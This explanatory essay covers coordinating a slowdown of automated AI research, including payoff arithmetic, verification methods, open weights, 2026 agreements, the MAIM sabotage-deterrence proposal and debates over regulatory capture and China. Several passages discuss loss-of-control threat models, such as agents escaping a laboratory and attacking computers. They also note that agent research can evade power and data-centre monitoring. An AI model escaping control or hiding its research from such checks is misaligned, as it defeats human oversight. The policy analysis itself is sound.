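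A law could change the scores by fining a company that moves early. Moving early gains a company one point whatever its rival does, so the expected fine has to exceed one point. A fine worth two points is enough if regulators catch every offender, but if they catch only half, the expected fine is one point and moving early is as good as waiting.

With shared monitoring, each company can wait on the condition that the other does too. If one moves early, it scores 4 only until its rival notices and also moves.

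A limit is also more likely to hold when companies face the same choice repeatedly, as they do when they release several models a year. Suppose that once either company moves early, the other never waits again. If *q* is the chance after each round that there will be another, waiting is worth 3/(1 − *q*) in total and moving is worth 4 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Waiting is worth more if *q* is above about 33%. If an early move goes unnoticed for one extra round, *q* has to be above about 58%. Full recursive self-improvement could make *q* very low, because the company that moved first might get too far ahead for its rival to respond.

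The scores also depend on what each company believes about the danger. If A thought that moving first was risky enough to be worth only 2, it would wait whenever it expected B to wait. Reassuring each company that the other would wait would then matter more than punishing a company for moving first.

Companies may not be allowed to make such a deal on their own, because competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support.

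### A third developer

An agreement between companies A and B does not bind company C. Suppose C is eight months behind and keeps its pace. If A and B stop, C catches up in eight months. If they continue at half speed, C catches up in 16. C might take longer, because developers that are behind learn from the leaders' models and papers, and a slowdown would give C less to learn from. The lead still limits how long A and B can slow down before C catches up, unless C slows down too.

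In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposed a rule that needs no agreement. His rule is that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard says that by definition the frontier would not advance, but another company could use the best model to build a better one. The rule would therefore reduce the leader's advantage more reliably than it would slow progress. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement and offered the idea as a test of companies that say they do.

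### How could anyone check?

Large training runs are hard to hide completely. Leading models take roughly 10^27 operations to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If a chip does 10^15 useful operations a second and draws two kilowatts, including cooling, a 90-day run would need about 129,000 chips and 257 megawatts, as much electricity as roughly 200,000 American homes use.

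Research by AI agents leaves much weaker traces. If 1% of those chips ran research agents, a power meter would show nothing unusual, and the agents' work would look like that of a model writing software for customers.

| Source of evidence | A large training run | AI agents doing research |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and location records | Show who has enough chips for one | Show only how many agents an owner could run |
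| Electricity use | Reveals a site that is big enough, but not what it is doing | Reveals almost nothing |
| Reports from data centres on who used which chips | Can reveal a long job on thousands of chips | Can miss agents among ordinary customers |
| Inspectors with access to logs and code | Can confirm its size and purpose | Can identify it if the logs are complete |
| Whistleblowers | Can reveal a hidden run | Can reveal it if they know about it and can safely report it |

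A developer could make a training run less visible by splitting it between ten 26-megawatt sites, or by running it in a data centre that normally serves customers. Chip records would still help, because someone has to own the chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that governments track chip shipments and inventories, and use chips that report their location.

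Outsiders need people or software inside a company to find out whether it is using a new model for research. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would read a project's code and commands on site and report only whether it followed the rules, without revealing secrets. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI, so neither could build it alone.

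Whistleblowers are useful because secret research normally involves many people. They may become less useful as AI takes over more of the work, since a project run by ten people and thousands of AI agents has only ten potential whistleblowers.

Anthropic thinks breaches of a limit are much harder to detect for AI than for other technologies, and it treats verifying that everyone has complied as a higher standard than detecting a breach. It writes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Countries have built verification systems before, such as the one for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic notes that the infrastructure and trust took decades to develop.

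### Models that anyone can download

Inspection can't contain a model once its weights are published, because nobody can recall the copies. Published weights could also undermine a waiting period. An American company 20 days into a 60-day wait could download an equally strong model from a Chinese developer and use that for its research. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover every model a company uses, including other developers'.

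Limits on computing power would still have some effect. Amodei points out that people need chips to run an open model (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). A hobbyist with a downloaded model could not run a million research agents, but a large cloud company could.

An effective limit on open models has to apply before publication, which is why their supporters are suspicious of safety standards. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned in August of a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", as Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports. FINRA is the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. He expects that voluntary standards and tests would become mandatory and put open models at a disadvantage. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights, according to Willison (2026),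 but it does want a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model.

### What companies and governments have agreed

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic set out conditions for a joint pause. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the others verifiably did. It thinks a pause by one company would achieve much less, mainly changing which company was in front.

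The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control. According to Quartz (2026), Jack Clark responded to such doubts by citing the history of nuclear diplomacy, in which fierce rivals still managed to limit their weapons. Others questioned the timing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the call came only days after Anthropic's reported filing to sell shares at a valuation close to $1 trillion. The conditions for a pause are so demanding that Anthropic could support one in principle without expecting to have to carry it out. But a company that wanted only publicity had little reason to list the obstacles so carefully.

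The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July, and by early August 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. As The Decoder notes, it does not call for a pause, and the signatories disagree among themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the wording. Broad support for such a letter is therefore weak evidence that companies would accept a particular limit.

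In September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI wrote to the companies. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), calls coordinated pacing "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came on 29 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia accepted four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and outside audits, and board scrutiny. The accord is voluntary, but Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) adds that it leaves open the possibility of later legislation.

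Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not directly slow research, but the outside auditors it calls for could later check whether the companies kept to a limit.

The United States and China have agreed on less. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps.

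Neither country has publicly accepted a limit on automated AI research or a way to inspect the other's data centres. The hotline could still prevent some misunderstandings, for example if agents escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not think a voluntary moratorium would work. They argue that militaries want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would continue, fearing that the other was working in secret. They propose that states deter one another by threatening to disable any project that seeks dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

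The reasoning is that a state has two grounds to fear a rival that starts full recursive self-improvement. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may become powerful enough to dominate everyone else. Either way, other states would rather stop the project than wait. Their possible responses form a ladder:

1. They spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
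2. They sabotage the project covertly, for example by degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. They openly attack data centres or power plants with software, or delete code.
4. They attack the same targets physically.
5. They attack many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and that the threat already exists because sabotage is fairly easy. A state could try to protect a data centre by building it underground, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as normal, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, avoid fortifying data centres, build them far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states.

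One objection to MAIM is that states may not be able to detect the projects they are supposed to deter. Unlike a nuclear missile launch, AI agents doing research are easy to mistake for ordinary computing. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a moratorium partly because nobody can verify it, but MAIM also requires states to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. They reply that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. A state acting on its own also needs less proof than a treaty court would.

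However, acting on weak evidence leads to false alarms. Suppose a state watches 50 foreign projects, and each has an independent 2% chance a year of looking dangerous when it isn't. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 64%. A country attacked by mistake might retaliate, especially if it thought the attack was meant to give its rival the lead.

Sabotage may also work only briefly. A developer with copies of its weights and code can restart elsewhere, and if progress is accelerating, a late attack might achieve little. MAIM doesn't address a race between companies in the same country, which a government would normally control through its laws. MAIM could give governments a reason to negotiate, but relying on it instead of an agreement would be dangerous.

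### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company or industry gets the government to regulate in its favour. He says Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that it can easily follow and smaller competitors cannot. On the All-In podcast in March, he objected to a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", as the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports. He expects models to wait in long queues for a regulator's approval, which he compares to the DMV, the American agency that issues driving licences.

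Sacks also argues that concentrated control is dangerous. He wrote that Amodei believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". If only a few approved companies have strong models, customers and governments depend on them, and a mistake or abuse by one of them affects everyone.

In November he criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. Today's leading models use about 100 times as many, so he argues that the rule would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he has also said companies need no permission from Washington to slow down.

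Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Anthropic's June framework fits this description because its minimum for revenue or research spending would exempt a small developer even if it trained a large model. But Congress could drop that minimum, and Sacks would then be right about the burden on small developers.

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, argues that regulation and competition can coexist, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Large chains probably find those rules easier to follow, but the public is still better off with them. The comparison works for safety tests in general, but less well for an industry where a new competitor needs billions of dollars of chips before it can start operating.

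Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself, and Anthropic has done so with its 14-day trial and its training delay. The prisoner's dilemma explains why a company might not go much further alone. Whether a rule amounts to regulatory capture depends on whom it burdens. Compulsory audits are a small burden for Anthropic because it already has them, whereas a long wait only for frontier models would hold back the leaders and give others time to catch up.

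### Who should decide?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepts that a commercial race is dangerous and that Amodei is probably sincere, but he objects to letting the industry design its own rules. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them if they get in its way, and that its worry about risk has not led it to delay its sale of shares.

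Like Gyges, Karpf rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks have to admit their supervisors or face heavy fines. He also sees a problem with pay, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's staff will eventually apply for jobs there, and those who earn the same will probably depend on the industry's money. He compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

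Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and his November essay proposes legislation. These proposals answer the charge that he wants pure self-regulation, but they leave open Karpf's question about who writes the rules. A government could hire the evaluators itself and pay them from a levy on all large developers, so that no company chose or funded its own. Karpf's argument therefore supports a limit enforced by a public body, and is compatible with a stricter limit than Amodei wants.

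Among countries, Amodei's plan starts with coordination between democracies. The Toda Peace Institute, which studies conflict and disarmament, thinks this is too narrow for risks that affect everyone. It wants a United Nations process on verification and a body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. This body would have a better claim to represent countries without frontier companies, but it could act only if the United States and China gave it access to their data centres.

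### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Sacks argues that regulation would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints". Axios reports that American companies and policymakers share this fear, and that Chinese open-weight models are catching up. If AI brings military power, or if the first country to automate AI research stays ahead for years, a government that slowed its own companies could permanently lose an important advantage.

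Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It has written that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei considers a general pause both infeasible and undesirable. He proposes restricting China's access to chips while negotiating with it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. If export controls lengthen the American lead, the United States can use part of it to develop AI more cautiously. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait between models would use up about four months of that lead.

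Kahn adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on some matters, such as labelling AI-generated content, so it does not reject all regulation. This is weak evidence that China would limit its most advanced research, since a labelling rule does little to weaken a country's position in a military competition.

A lead is also worth less if the leader loses control of its AI. Before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race could accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control because falling behind seemed worse. If both governments came to believe that losing control would make a lead less valuable, each would have a reason to wait as long as the other did.

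Export controls could make such a deal harder to reach. China might see a joint limit as a way to make the American lead permanent. It might also refuse inspections because they could also help the United States find targets for sabotage. American negotiators may have to offer something in return, such as access to more chips in data centres that inspectors can visit.
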